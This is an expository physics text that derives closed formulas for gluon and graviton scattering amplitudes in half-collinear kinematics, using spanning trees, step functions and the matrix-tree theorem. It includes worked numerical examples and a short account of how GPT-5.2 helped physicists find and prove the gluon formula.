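$$\mathrm{sg}_{m,m+1}\,\Theta\!\left(\frac{[n,1\cdots m]}{[m,m{+}1]}\right)=\tfrac12\big(\mathrm{sg}_{m,m+1}+\mathrm{sg}_{n,1\cdots m}\big).$$

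Multiplying these factors for $m=1$ to $n-2$ reproduces the formula.

### Consistency checks

Colour-ordered amplitudes must satisfy several general conditions, but it is not obvious from either the recursion or the product formula that these conditions hold. Guevara and colleagues report verifying five of them by explicit calculation for the recursion's solution.

Rotating the ordering around the circle must leave the value unchanged, and reversing the ordering must multiply it by $(-1)^n$. A third condition, U(1) decoupling, holds because a photon-like particle without colour does not interact with gluons. If one gluon moves through all possible positions while the others keep their order, the amplitudes must sum to zero. In the four-particle example, moving gluon 1 through the ordering 234 gives 1234, 2134 and 2314. The last is a rotated reflection of 1324, so the sum is $1+0-1=0$. The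 Kleiss-Kuijf relations extend this condition to further combinations of orderings.

The fifth condition is Weinberg's soft theorem, which fixes how an amplitude behaves as the energy of one gluon goes to zero. For a soft gluon $s$ between neighbours $a$ and $b$, it requires

$$\lim_{\omega_s\to0}A_{\cdots a\,s\,b\cdots}=\tfrac12\big(\mathrm{sg}_{as}+\mathrm{sg}_{sb}\big)\,A_{\cdots a\,b\cdots}.$$

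The product formula makes this easy to see for the last outgoing gluon. By momentum conservation $[n,\,1\cdots n{-}2]=[n{-}1,\,n]$, so the factor with $m=n-2$ equals that gluon's soft factor even at finite energy. The theorem takes more work to check for the other outgoing gluons.

The decay region singles out the minus gluon, so rotating the labels leads to a different region, where another gluon is the incoming one. Rotation therefore extends the product formula to those regions but cannot be used to test it within the original one. The other four conditions do constrain the formula in the original region, and it satisfies all of them.

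### How the formula was found

Strominger, Skinner and Guevara had suspected for some time that these amplitudes were not zero. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), Guevara worked out a very complicated expression for them that the three could not simplify. They gave it to ChatGPT in the spring of 2025, but the model of that time "just fumbled", in Strominger's words. Early in 2026, Strominger brought the problem to OpenAI at the invitation of Lupsasca, his former student, though neither expected a breakthrough.

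OpenAI reports that the physicists had calculated the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons, which gave the long sums of signs described above, and that GPT-5.2 Pro reduced these to short products in the decay region, noticed the pattern and proposed the formula for every $n$. The preprint's five-gluon product contains a misprint. In the preprint's labels, with the minus gluon first, one factor is printed as $\mathrm{sg}_{45}+\mathrm{sg}_{54}$, which is always zero, while the general formula gives $\mathrm{sg}_{45}+\mathrm{sg}_{51}$.

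An internal OpenAI model, which the company describes as a scaffolded version of GPT-5.2, then worked on the problem for about 12 hours. It arrived at the same formula and produced a proof. The physicists spent another week analyzing the solution, checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper.

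## From ordered chains to trees: the graviton recursion

Ordered gluons merge only with their neighbours, but gravitons carry no colour, so any graviton can merge with any other. The March paper follows the same sequence of steps as the gluon calculation, but this difference changes nearly every object in the calculation.

### Two changes to the starting recursion

Let $S$ be a set of positive-helicity gravitons, and let $\mathcal F_S$ be the sum of all tree diagrams in which they merge into a single line. The last merger joins a line carrying some group $A$ of them to a line carrying the remaining group $B$. The Berends-Giele recursion becomes

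$$\mathcal F_S=\frac{1}{P_S^2+i\epsilon}\sum_{A\sqcup B=S}[A,B]^2\,\mathcal F_A\,\mathcal F_B,$$

with $\mathcal F=1$ for a single graviton. $P_S$ is the total momentum of the set, and $[A,B]$ is the square bracket of the two groups' summed $\tilde\lambda$ spinors. According to the chat transcript that OpenAI (2026) published, the physicists wrote this formula into their prompt and pointed out both of its differences from the gluon version.

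One difference is the range of the sum. An ordered list of $m$ gluons can be cut in $m-1$ places, whereas a set of $m$ gravitons can be split into two nonempty groups in $2^{m-1}-1$ ways. For ten particles, that is 9 cuts for gluons and 511 splits for gravitons. For three particles, the graviton sum has just one extra diagram. *Self-Dual Gravity* (2016), which studies the restricted version of gravity that this recursion governs, lists three ways to merge three gravitons: 1 and 2 first, 2 and 3 first, or 1 and 3 first, the last of which is impossible for ordered gluons.

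The other difference is that the bracket is squared, which reflects the two powers of momentum in a gravitational vertex. Since $p_{12}^2=\langle12\rangle[12]$, two gluons give $1/\langle12\rangle$ and two gravitons give $[12]/\langle12\rangle$. Each merger leaves one extra square bracket, which is why graviton amplitudes take continuous values while gluon amplitudes take whole numbers.

### Spanning trees in place of the Parke-Taylor chain

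The Parke-Taylor chain links gluon 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and so on. Without an ordering, no such chain has priority over any other. For generic momenta, the graviton solution is therefore a sum over every pattern of links that connects all the particles without closing a loop, in other words over all spanning trees $T$ on the set $S$:

$$\mathrm T_S=\sum_{T}\;\prod_{(u,v)\in T}\frac{[uv]^2}{p_{uv}^2+i\epsilon}=\sum_{T}\;\prod_{(u,v)\in T}\frac{[uv]}{z_u-z_v+i\epsilon\,\mathrm{sg}_{uv}}.$$

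The product runs over the links of the tree. By Cayley's theorem, $m$ gravitons have $m^{m-2}$ spanning trees, so three gravitons have three and four have 16. The March paper calls them Cayley trees to distinguish them from Feynman diagrams, which are also trees at this level of approximation. The points of a spanning tree are the particles, and each link involves only the two particles it connects. In a Feynman diagram, the particles are at the ends of the lines, and an internal line can carry the momentum of a large group of them.

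Rewriting the sum in terms of spanning trees makes every denominator the squared momentum of a pair, as in the Parke-Taylor chain. It does not reduce the number of terms. Four merging gravitons have 16 spanning trees and 15 Feynman diagrams with three-particle vertices.

This part of the construction predates GPT-5.2. *Self-Dual Gravity* obtained the merging sum for gravitons of a single helicity as a sum over trees on $n$ points, and noted that it also equals a determinant. Similar trees appear in the simplest amplitudes that are nonzero for generic momenta, those with two minus gravitons. In 2009, Dung Nguyen, Marcus Spradlin, Anastasia Volovich and Congkao Wen wrote the stripped version of these amplitudes, with $n-1$ and $n$ as the minus gravitons, as

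$$\widetilde M_n=\sum_{T}\;\frac{\prod_{a}t_a^{\,d_a-2}}{\langle n{-}1\,n\rangle^{2}}\;\prod_{(a,b)\in T}\frac{[ab]}{\langle ab\rangle},\qquad t_a=\langle a\,n{-}1\rangle\langle a\,n\rangle,$$

where $T$ runs over the spanning trees on the $n-2$ plus gravitons and $d_a$ is the number of links at graviton $a$. Each link contributes the same ratio $[ab]/\langle ab\rangle$ as in $\mathrm T_S$, and the factors $t_a$ bring in the two minus gravitons.

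Andrew Hodges found a determinant for the same amplitudes in 2012, and Bo Feng and Song He showed later that year that the matrix-tree theorem connects the two forms. The theorem turns a sum over spanning trees into the determinant of a matrix made from the link weights, provided each link has the same weight in every tree. *Gravity MHV amplitudes via Berends-Giele currents* (2025) derived the two-minus formula from the Feynman rules of gravity, starting from the known tree sum for all-plus gravitons. Berends, Giele and Hans Kuijf had described that result in the 1980s as "hard to obtain directly from quantum gravity".

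### The squared momentum, link by link

In the gluon case, a telescoping sum along the chain shows that the chain solves the recursion. Trees need a version that works for branching patterns. Take any spanning tree on $S$ and delete the link between $u$ and $v$. The tree falls into two pieces, a group $A_e$ that contains $u$ and a group $B_e$ that contains $v$, where $e$ labels the deleted link. The claim is that for *every* spanning tree

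$$P_S^2=\sum_{e=(u,v)}\langle uv\rangle\,[A_e,B_e].$$

To prove it, we expand each $[A_e,B_e]$ into brackets $[ij]$ with $i$ in one group and $j$ in the other. The bracket $[ij]$ appears only for links whose removal separates $i$ from $j$, which in a tree are exactly the links on the unique path between them. Swapping $u$ and $v$ reverses the sign of both brackets in a term and leaves their product unchanged, so we can orient every link on the path from $i$ towards $j$. The coefficient of $[ij]$ is then the sum of the steps $z_u-z_v$ along the path, where the intermediate points cancel to leave $z_i-z_j=\langle ij\rangle$. Summing $\langle ij\rangle[ij]$ over all pairs gives the squared total momentum.

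For the tree in which graviton 1 is linked to both 2 and 3, for example, the identity reads

$$P_{123}^2=\langle12\rangle\,[13,2]+\langle13\rangle\,[12,3].$$

The bracket $[23]$ enters the first term with a minus sign and the second with a plus sign, so its coefficient is $-(z_1-z_2)+(z_1-z_3)=z_2-z_3$, as required. If the tree is the chain $1,2,\dots,m$, the identity reduces to the gluon paper's telescoping sum.

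The identity explains why trees and the squared bracket belong together. Ignore the $i\epsilon$ for the moment and multiply the contribution of one tree by $P_S^2$. In the term for link $e$, the factor $\langle uv\rangle$ cancels that link's denominator, so that

$$P_S^2\prod_{e}\frac{[uv]}{\langle uv\rangle}=\sum_{e}\,[A_e,B_e]\,[uv]\prod_{e'\neq e}\frac{[u'v']}{\langle u'v'\rangle},$$

where $u'$ and $v'$ are the ends of link $e'$. Now sum over all trees. A tree with one link singled out amounts to a split of $S$ into two groups $A$ and $B$, a spanning tree on each group, and a choice of one link between them. Holding the split and the two smaller trees fixed, the sum of $[uv]$ over all possible connecting links is $[A,B]$. Together with the bracket that the momentum identity supplies, this makes $[A,B]^2$, and the result is

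$$P_S^2\,\mathrm T_S=\sum_{A\sqcup B=S}[A,B]^2\,\mathrm T_A\,\mathrm T_B .$$

The graviton recursion has two powers of the bracket. One comes from the momentum flowing across the cut, and the other from the many ways to reconnect the two halves. Ordered gluons can reconnect only between neighbours $j$ and $j+1$, so their recursion has a single power.

The amplitude then vanishes for generic momenta, by the argument Miller gives for both theories. *Self-Dual Gravity* had already used this argument to conclude that all such amplitudes with more than three gravitons are zero.

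### Signs become absolute values

At half-collinear momenta all the denominators reach zero together, and the $i\epsilon$ has to come back. Define $b_e=\mathrm{sg}_{uv}\,(z_u-z_v)$ for each link. The factors that a single link contributes to the gluon chain and to the graviton trees are

$$\text{gluons: }\ \frac{1}{z_u-z_v+i\epsilon\,\mathrm{sg}_{uv}}=\frac{\mathrm{sg}_{uv}}{b_e+i\epsilon},\qquad\quad
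\text{gravitons: }\ \frac{[uv]}{z_u-z_v+i\epsilon\,\mathrm{sg}_{uv}}=\frac{|[uv]|}{b_e+i\epsilon}.$$

The denominators are now identical. The numerator for gluons is the sign $\mathrm{sg}_{uv}$, which for gravitons is multiplied by the leftover bracket to give $[uv]\,\mathrm{sg}_{uv}=|[uv]|$. This difference persists to the end of the calculation.

The master identity from the gluon paper applies to any list of denominators $b_k$ with coefficients $a_k$ that satisfy $\sum a_kb_k=0$. For a tree on $m$ gravitons, use the $m-1$ link variables $b_e$ and the squared total momentum, with coefficients

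$$b_0=P_S^2,\quad a_0=1,\qquad\quad a_e=-\,\mathrm{sg}_{uv}\,[A_e,B_e].$$

The link-by-link formula for $P_S^2$ guarantees the required relation. It holds separately for each tree, so the master identity also applies to one tree at a time. Integrating over $b_0$ removes the delta function of $\sum a_kb_k$ on one side and the delta function of $b_0$ on the other. Because $a_0$ is positive, the coefficients can never all be negative, and only the product of step functions $\Theta(a_e)$ remains:

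$$\prod_e\frac{1}{b_e+i\epsilon}=i^{1-m}\prod_e\Theta\!\left(-\frac{[A_e,B_e]}{[uv]}\right)\delta(z_u-z_v)\;+\;\frac{1}{P_S^2+i\epsilon}\sum_e\mathrm{sg}_{uv}[A_e,B_e]\prod_{e'\ne e}\frac{1}{b_{e'}+i\epsilon}.$$

Multiplying by all the $|[uv]|$ and summing over trees regroups the last term exactly as before. The outcome is the graviton counterpart of the corrected Parke-Taylor identity,

$$\mathrm T_S=\delta_SV_S+\frac{1}{P_S^2+i\epsilon}\sum_{A\sqcup B=S}[A,B]^2\,\mathrm T_A\,\mathrm T_B,$$

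with a contact term whose coefficient is the retarded vertex

$$V_S=\sum_{T}\;\prod_{e=(u,v)\in T}|[uv]|\;\Theta\!\left(-\frac{[A_e,B_e]}{[uv]}\right).$$

The symbol $\delta_S$ again stands for $i^{1-m}$ times the delta functions that make all the $z$'s in the set coincide. It factors out of the sum because every spanning tree gives the same product of delta functions. This holds because the link differences of any two trees are related by a linear change of variables with determinant $\pm1$. The advanced vertex $\bar V_S$ has a plus sign inside the step function, as for gluons.

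A tree therefore contributes to $V_S$ only if, at every link, the bracket of the two separated groups has the opposite sign to the bracket of the two particles at the ends. It contributes to $\bar V_S$ only if the signs agree at every link. Trees with a mixture of the two contribute to neither. For a single graviton both vertices equal 1. For two gravitons the groups are the particles themselves, so the ratio is 1 and

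$$V_{12}=0,\qquad \bar V_{12}=|[12]|,$$

where two gluons had $V_{12}=0$ and $\bar V_{12}=\mathrm{sg}_{12}$. With three or more particles there is a further difference. The gluon vertex is a single product, equal to 1, $-1$ or 0, but the graviton vertex is a sum of products that are never negative, and its size grows with the brackets.

### Preamplitudes and the last graviton

Because of the contact term, $\mathrm T_S$ does not solve the full recursion by itself, just as the Parke-Taylor chain did not. The gluon solution summed over the ways to cut a list into consecutive blocks. The graviton solution sums over set partitions, which are all the ways to sort the particles into groups regardless of order:

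$$\mathcal F_S=\sum_{S=S_1\sqcup\cdots\sqcup S_A}\mathrm T_{K_1\cdots K_A}\prod_{a=1}^{A}\bar M_{S_a}\,\delta_{S_a}.$$

$K_a$ is the total $\tilde\lambda$ of group $S_a$, and $\mathrm T_{K_1\cdots K_A}$ is the tree factor with the groups as its points. Four particles allow 15 set partitions, compared with eight ways to cut an ordered list of four. The weights $\bar M_S$ are the graviton preamplitudes. Substituting the solution into the recursion fixes them in the same way as for gluons, and the result is

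$$\bar M_{i}=1,\qquad \bar M_{ij}=0,\qquad \bar M_S=-\sum_{\substack{S=S_1\sqcup\cdots\sqcup S_A\\A\ge3}}V_{K_1\cdots K_A}\prod_{a=1}^{A}\bar M_{S_a}.$$

For three gravitons, $\bar M_{123}=-V_{123}$. For four, every partition into three groups contains a pair, whose preamplitude is zero, so $\bar M_{1234}=-V_{1234}$. For five, partitions into a triple and two single gravitons also contribute products of two vertices.

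The minus graviton enters in the last step. As for gluons, one takes $S=\{1,\dots,n-1\}$, multiplies $\mathcal F_S$ by $-ip_n^2$ and lets $p_n^2$ go to zero. The momentum in each group is already massless, so only the tree factor of the groups needs work, and again one tree at a time is enough. By momentum conservation $p_n^2=P_S^2$, so the link-by-link formula gives $p_n^2=\sum_e a_eb_e$, this time with $a_e=+\,\mathrm{sg}_{uv}[A_e,B_e]$. Each $b_e$ cancels one denominator:

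$$p_n^2\prod_e\frac{|[uv]|}{b_e+i\epsilon}=\Big(\prod_e|[uv]|\Big)\sum_e a_e\prod_{e'\ne e}\frac{1}{b_{e'}+i\epsilon}.$$

The sum on the right has the form that the master identity requires, now with the links alone as denominators. The delta function of $\sum a_eb_e$ comes from the overall momentum conservation, which forces $p_n^2$ to zero when the last graviton is massless. This time all the coefficients can be positive or all negative, so both terms of the identity survive. The all-positive term has the step functions of $\bar V$ and the all-negative term those of $V$. Summing over trees and collecting the groups gives the general recursion for the stripped amplitude:

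$$M_{1\cdots n}=\sum_{\substack{\{1,\dots,n-1\}=S_1\sqcup\cdots\sqcup S_A\\A\ge2}}\big(\bar V_{K_1\cdots K_A}-V_{K_1\cdots K_A}\big)\prod_{a=1}^{A}\bar M_{S_a}.$$

This holds for all half-collinear momenta away from the walls where one of the brackets inside a step function vanishes. Each term is a product of $n-2$ absolute values of brackets, multiplied by step functions. In each region of momentum space, the amplitude is therefore a polynomial of degree $n-2$ in the square brackets, and the polynomial changes from one region to the next. The polynomial in the corresponding gluon formula has degree zero, so the gluon amplitude is constant in each region.

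Repeatedly inserting the definition of the preamplitudes turns the recursion into an explicit formula for any number of gravitons,

$$M_{1\cdots n}=\sum_{\tau}\,\big(\bar V_r-V_r\big)\prod_{v\neq r}\big(-V_v\big).$$

Here $\tau$ runs over a different kind of tree, which records how the particles are grouped. Its leaves are the gravitons $1,\dots,n-1$, whose lines merge step by step until they reach the root $r$. At least two lines enter the root, and at least three enter every other vertex $v$. Each vertex function takes the total $\tilde\lambda$ of each incoming line as input and is itself a sum over the spanning trees that link those lines. There is one grouping tree for $n=4$, and there are five for $n=5$ and 16 for $n=6$. The gluon amplitude has a formula of the same form, but its grouping trees must respect the colour order.

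### Three and four gravitons

The smallest case has one partition, $\{1\},\{2\}$, and the recursion returns

$$M_{123}=\bar V_{12}-V_{12}=|[12]|,$$

the value that followed earlier from the known three-graviton amplitude.

With four gravitons, any partition of $\{1,2,3\}$ into two groups contains a pair and drops out. What remains is $M_{1234}=\bar V_{123}-V_{123}$, a sum over three spanning trees with two links each. If $r$ and $s$ are the ratios at a tree's two links, then

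$$\Theta(r)\Theta(s)-\Theta(-r)\Theta(-s)=\tfrac12\big(\mathrm{sg}(r)+\mathrm{sg}(s)\big),$$

so every tree contributes half a sum of two terms, one for each link. The six terms combine in pairs, because each way to separate one graviton from the other two occurs in two trees. Graviton 1, for instance, hangs from 2 in one tree and from 3 in another, and the link between 2 and 3 is present both times. The two terms add up to

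$$|[23]|\;\mathrm{sg}([1,23])\,\big([12]+[13]\big)=|[23]|\,|[1,23]|=|[23]|\,|[14]|,$$

where the last step uses momentum conservation. The other two pairs work the same way, and the complete amplitude is

$$M_{1234}=\tfrac12\Big(|[12]|\,|[34]|+|[13]|\,|[24]|+|[14]|\,|[23]|\Big).$$

The step functions have disappeared. The four-gluon amplitude jumps between $1$, $0$ and $-1$, while this one is continuous, with kinks where a bracket passes through zero. The formula simplifies further because the products $[12][34]$, $[13][42]$ and $[14][23]$ always sum to zero, a standard identity for two-component spinors. The largest of their three absolute values therefore equals the sum of the other two, so half the sum of all three is the largest absolute value.

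At the four-particle point used earlier, with $\omega=1,1,1,-3$ and $\tilde z=0,1,5,2$, the three products are 9, 15 and 24, and

$$M_{1234}=\frac{9+15+24}{2}=24.$$

The table shows the same calculation tree by tree. The last two columns repeat it at a second point, $\omega=1,-1,1,-1$ and $\tilde z=0,1,3,2$, where two particles are incoming and two are outgoing.

| Links of the tree | First point: product of brackets | First point: contribution | Second point: product of brackets | Second point: contribution |
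|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2, 2–3 | 4 | $+4$ (in $\bar V$) | 2 | $-2$ (in $V$) |
| 1–3, 3–2 | 20 | $+20$ (in $\bar V$) | 6 | $+6$ (in $\bar V$) |
| 2–1, 1–3 | 5 | 0 (mixed signs) | 3 | 0 (mixed signs) |
| Total | | 24 | | 4 |

At the first point, $V_{123}$ is zero and the whole amplitude comes from $\bar V_{123}$. At the second point, the chain from 1 to 2 to 3 has the wrong sign at both links, so it belongs to $V_{123}$ and enters with a minus sign. The closed formula gives $(1+3+4)/2=4$ there, which matches the sum over trees.

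### Five gravitons

Five gravitons are the first case in which a preamplitude contributes. Besides the partition of $\{1,2,3,4\}$ into single particles, there are four partitions into one particle and a triple. A two-group vertex has $V=0$ and $\bar V=|[i,jkl]|$, which momentum conservation turns into $|[i5]|$. The amplitude is

$$M_{12345}=\bar V_{1234}-V_{1234}-\sum_{i=1}^{4}|[i5]|\;V_{jkl},$$

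where $j,k,l$ are the three members of $\{1,2,3,4\}$ other than $i$. The five-gluon formula has the same structure, but with only two triples, 123 and 234, because the others are not consecutive.

Written out, the graviton expression has 44 terms. Each of the two four-particle vertices is a sum over 16 trees, and each of the four triples adds three more, which makes $2\times16+4\times3$. The step functions make many of these terms vanish at any given point, but which ones vanish depends on the momenta. The same count gives six terms for four gravitons and 510 for six. The pairwise cancellation that reduced the four-graviton result to three products helps only for four gravitons, and the growth in the number of terms causes the same problem as the long sums of signs did for gluons.

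### What replaces the gluon checks

Guevara and colleagues tested their gluon recursion against five conditions. Four of them (rotation, reflection, U(1) decoupling and the Kleiss-Kuijf relations) relate different colour orderings. Gravitons have no colour orderings, so a single requirement replaces these four: the stripped amplitude must not change under any permutation of the $n$ labels.

Part of this symmetry is automatic because the recursion sums over all partitions and all trees, so permuting the plus gravitons $1,\dots,n-1$ only rearranges terms. Symmetry under exchanges involving graviton $n$ is not automatic, since the recursion treats that label separately. For four gravitons, the closed formula is visibly symmetric in all four labels. For five, a numerical example shows how much the symmetry depends on the way different terms combine.

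Take four outgoing gravitons with $\omega=1$ and $\tilde z=0$, $1$, $3$ and $12$, and a fifth with $\omega=-4$ and $\tilde z=4$. If the fifth graviton has the last label, all the $V$'s vanish, six of the 16 trees contribute to $\bar V_{1234}$, and the amplitude is 1,872. Now give the last label to the graviton at $\tilde z=0$ instead. A different set of trees contributes, and the three parts of the formula become

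$$\bar V=3168+576=3744,\qquad V=264+216+432+528=1440,\qquad \text{triples}=1\times36+3\times132=432.$$

The total is $3744-1440-432=1872$, as the symmetry between the minus graviton and the others requires. Without the preamplitudes, the total would be $2304$ and the symmetry would fail.

The fifth gluon condition, Weinberg's soft theorem, has a direct counterpart for gravity. If $\omega_s$ goes to zero for a plus graviton $s$, the leading behaviour must be

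$$M_{1\cdots n}\;\longrightarrow\;\tfrac12\sum_{i\neq s}|[si]|\;M_{1\cdots\hat s\cdots n},$$

where the hat means that graviton $s$ is absent. A soft gluon attaches only to its two neighbours in the colour order, and each attachment contributes a sign. A soft graviton attaches to every other particle, because gravity acts on all of them, and each attachment contributes an absolute value.

The four-graviton formula passes this test almost at sight. When graviton 1 becomes soft, momentum conservation for the other three makes $|[34]|$, $|[24]|$ and $|[23]|$ equal, and each of them is the three-graviton amplitude $M_{234}$. Pulling out this common factor leaves

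$$M_{1234}\;\longrightarrow\;\tfrac12\big(|[12]|+|[13]|+|[14]|\big)\,M_{234}.$$

The five-graviton check uses every part of the recursion. In the transcript OpenAI published, the leading terms come from three sources when graviton 1 is soft. Trees in which graviton 1 has a single link contribute through $\bar V_{1234}-V_{1234}$. The term $|[15]|\,V_{234}$ describes emission from the minus graviton. The remaining triples each contain graviton 1, so they are small, but they are of the same order as the other leading terms.

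The factor of one half weakens the soft factor less than it seems to. The brackets $[si]$ of graviton $s$ with all the others sum to zero by momentum conservation, so the positive and negative brackets have equal totals in absolute value. Half the sum of the absolute values is therefore the sum of the positive brackets.

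## The extra condition that gives a closed formula

For gluons, the long sums of signs became a short product when the momenta were restricted to the decay region, where in some frame the minus particle is incoming and all the others are outgoing. The proof had three steps: $V$ vanishes, the recursion reduces to $\bar V$, and $\bar V$ is a product. The first two steps carry over to gravitons with almost no change, but the third does not, and the closed formula for gravitons holds only in a smaller region.

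### The steps that carry over

Let $S$ be a set of at least two outgoing gravitons, so that every $\omega_i$ in it is positive. Deleting the link between $u$ and $v$ from a spanning tree on $S$ again leaves two groups, $A_e$ and $B_e$, with total weights $\Omega_{A_e}$, $\Omega_{B_e}$ and weighted averages $\tilde z_{A_e}$, $\tilde z_{B_e}$. The two brackets in the step function for this link are

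$$[A_e,B_e]=\Omega_{A_e}\Omega_{B_e}(\tilde z_{A_e}-\tilde z_{B_e}),\qquad [uv]=\omega_u\omega_v(\tilde z_u-\tilde z_v).$$

For the tree to contribute to $V_S$, these brackets must have opposite signs at every link. The weighted-variance identity rules this out:

$$\sum_{e=(u,v)}(\tilde z_u-\tilde z_v)\,[A_e,B_e]=\sum_{i<j}\omega_i\omega_j\,(\tilde z_i-\tilde z_j)^2 .$$

The identity above follows from the link-by-link formula for the squared momentum, $\sum_e(z_u-z_v)[A_e,B_e]=\sum_{i<j}(z_i-z_j)[ij]$, by replacing $z_i$ with $\tilde z_i$, since the formula is algebraic and holds for any numbers $z_i$. The identity's right-hand side is positive unless all the $\tilde z_i$ coincide. When it is positive, at least one link in every tree must have a positive term on the left, as for gluons. The step function for that link is then zero, so $V_S=0$.

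For three outgoing gravitons with $\omega=1$ and $\tilde z=0$, $1$ and $5$, the right-hand side of the identity is $1+25+16=42$. In the chain 1–2–3, the two links contribute 6 and 36, which add to 42. In the tree with graviton 1 in the middle, the link to graviton 2 contributes $-3$ and the link to graviton 3 contributes 45, which also add to 42. Some terms can be negative, but at least one must be positive because their sum is positive.

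The recursion then collapses as it did for gluons. Groups of outgoing gravitons also have positive total weights, so all preamplitudes of two or more gravitons vanish, and only the partition into single gravitons is left:

$$M_{1\cdots n}=\bar V_{1\cdots n-1}.$$

This reduces the five-graviton expression from 44 terms to 16, and the six-graviton expression from 510 to 125. In their March preprint, Guevara and colleagues state both steps only for the smaller region where they derive the closed formula. But the proof requires only positive weights, and the transcript OpenAI published gives it for the whole decay region.

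### Where the third step fails

The next step also begins as it did for gluons. Momentum conservation gives $\tilde\lambda_{B_e}=-\tilde\lambda_n-\tilde\lambda_{A_e}$, so $[A_e,B_e]=[n,A_e]$ and

$$M_{1\cdots n}=\sum_{T}\;\prod_{e=(u,v)\in T}|[uv]|\;\Theta\!\left(\frac{[n,A_e]}{[uv]}\right).$$

The sum runs over the spanning trees on the $n-1$ outgoing gravitons. The weighted average of all the outgoing gravitons is $\tilde z_n$. Because $\omega_n$ is negative, $[n,A_e]$ is positive if the weighted average of the group $A_e$ lies above $\tilde z_n$ and negative if it lies below.

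In Guevara and colleagues' gluon formula, the signs also depend on averages over groups, each made up of the first $m$ gluons in the colour order. This causes no difficulty because there is only one chain, so the groups are known in advance and the product over the chain's links is the answer. For gravitons, each tree gives a similar product, but every tree divides the particles into different groups, and the products must be summed.

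To see which trees contribute, give each outgoing graviton the charge

$$c_i=\omega_i(\tilde z_i-\tilde z_n).$$

The charges add up to zero because $\tilde z_n$ is the weighted average. The links of a tree can be pictured as pipes carrying a fluid, where each graviton below the average supplies $|c_i|$ units and each graviton above it absorbs $c_i$ units. A tree has no loops, so there is exactly one way to deliver the fluid, and in each pipe it flows towards the side whose total charge is positive. The sign of $[n,A_e]$ is the sign of the total charge of $A_e$, so the step function for a link equals 1 if the fluid in that pipe flows from lower to higher $\tilde z$, and 0 if it flows the other way. A tree contributes only if the fluid flows from lower to higher $\tilde z$ in every pipe.

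The usual tool for summing over spanning trees is the matrix-tree theorem. Give the link between $i$ and $j$ a weight $w_{ij}$. Form a matrix with $-w_{ij}$ off the diagonal and, in the $i$-th diagonal place, the sum of the weights of all links at $i$. Delete one row and the matching column. The determinant of what remains is the sum over all spanning trees of the product of their link weights. For three points,

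$$\det\begin{pmatrix}w_{12}+w_{13}&-w_{12}\\-w_{12}&w_{12}+w_{23}\end{pmatrix}=w_{12}w_{23}+w_{13}w_{23}+w_{12}w_{13},$$

which is one term for each of the three trees.

The theorem does not apply to the graviton sum, because a link can have different weights in different trees. For example, suppose three gravitons have $\tilde z=0$, $1$ and $5$. Their average is 2, so their charges are $-2$, $-1$ and $3$. In the chain 1–2–3, the pipe between gravitons 1 and 2 carries fluid from 1 up to 2, so the link has weight 1. In the chain 2–1–3, the same pipe carries fluid from 2 down to 1, so the link has weight 0.

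Without the step functions and with $|[ij]|$ as the weights, the determinant is $4+20+5=29$, whereas the amplitude is 24. The extra 5 comes from the tree with graviton 1 in the middle. In the decay region, the determinant without step functions is in general only an upper bound on the amplitude, because every term it adds is positive.

In a footnote, Guevara and colleagues point out that this dependence on the whole tree rules out a simple determinant like the one Hodges found for two minus gravitons. The transcript published by OpenAI shows where the determinant is lost. Before the last graviton becomes massless, the link weights are $[ij]^2/(p_{ij}^2+i\epsilon)$. These are the same in every tree, so the matrix-tree theorem applies. The master identity then replaces the denominators with delta functions and step functions, and the step functions depend on the groups on either side of a link.

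### One graviton above the average

The dependence on groups no longer prevents a closed formula if exactly one outgoing graviton has a $\tilde z$ above the average, which is called the outlier condition. Since all outgoing gravitons are interchangeable, we can label the outlier $n-1$ and the others 1 to $n-2$ in order of increasing $\tilde z$. The average $\tilde z_n$ then lies between $\tilde z_{n-2}$ and $\tilde z_{n-1}$.

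Geometrically, the condition means that the line through the origin of the $\tilde\lambda$ plane along $\tilde\lambda_n$ separates the outlier's $\tilde\lambda$ from those of all the other outgoing gravitons.

Under this condition, the sign of $[n,A]$ depends only on whether the group $A$ contains the outlier:

$$\mathrm{sg}([n,A])=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if } n-1\notin A,\\ +1 & \text{if } n-1\in A,\end{cases}$$

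for every group $A$ that is neither empty nor the full set of outgoing gravitons. To prove this, recall that $[n,A]$ has the sign of the total charge of $A$. Only the outlier has a positive charge. A group without it contains nothing but negative charges, so its total is negative. If a group does contain the outlier, the remaining gravitons form a group without it and have a negative total. All the charges together sum to zero, so the group with the outlier has a positive total.

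In terms of the pipes, a single graviton takes in fluid and all the others supply it, so the fluid in every pipe flows toward that outlier, whatever the amounts. With two or more gravitons above the average, the direction of flow in a pipe can depend on how much the gravitons on each side supply and take in, and therefore on the exact values of $\omega$ and $\tilde z$.

The term "decay region" can mislead readers of the March preprint's introduction. There, Guevara and colleagues describe the region as having one ingoing particle and all others outgoing, which is how the gluon paper defined its region, and they state the product formula for it. The full definition, in a later section that the introduction cites, also includes the outlier condition. Without that condition the formula is false in general, as an example below shows. Here "decay region" keeps its wider meaning from the gluon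 paper.

### Increasing trees and a triangular matrix

The fixed flow directions determine which trees contribute. If we root each tree at the outlier, every other graviton has a unique path to the root, and the fluid follows that path. For the tree to contribute, the fluid must run uphill, so $\tilde z$ must increase at every step, and so must the label in the numbering above. Such trees are called increasing trees.

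Counting them is simple. Graviton 1 can take its first step towards the root by linking to any of the $n-2$ gravitons above it, graviton 2 to any of $n-3$, and so on down to graviton $n-2$, which can only link to the outlier. That makes $(n-2)!$ increasing trees, compared with $(n-1)^{n-3}$ spanning trees in all:

| Gravitons $n$ | Spanning trees on the outgoing gravitons | Increasing trees |
|---|---|---|
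| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 16 | 6 |
| 6 | 125 | 24 |
| 10 | 4,782,969 | 40,320 |

The amplitude is now the sum over increasing trees of the product of all $|[uv]|$, without any step functions. Guevara and colleagues evaluate it with the directed matrix-tree theorem. In this version of the theorem, a link can have a different weight in each direction, and the sum includes only trees whose links all point towards a chosen root. The matrix has $-w_{i\to j}$ off the diagonal, and its $i$-th diagonal entry is the total weight of the arrows leaving $i$. The sum over trees equals the determinant of this matrix with the root's row and column removed.

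For the amplitude, $w_{i\to j}$ is $|[ij]|$ if $i<j$ and zero otherwise. The tree with graviton 1 in the middle, which caused trouble above, now gets the right value automatically, because it uses the arrow from 2 to 1, whose weight is zero. With five gravitons and graviton 4 as the root, the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}|[12]|+|[13]|+|[14]| & -|[12]| & -|[13]|\\ 0 & |[23]|+|[24]| & -|[23]|\\ 0&0&|[34]|\end{pmatrix}.$$

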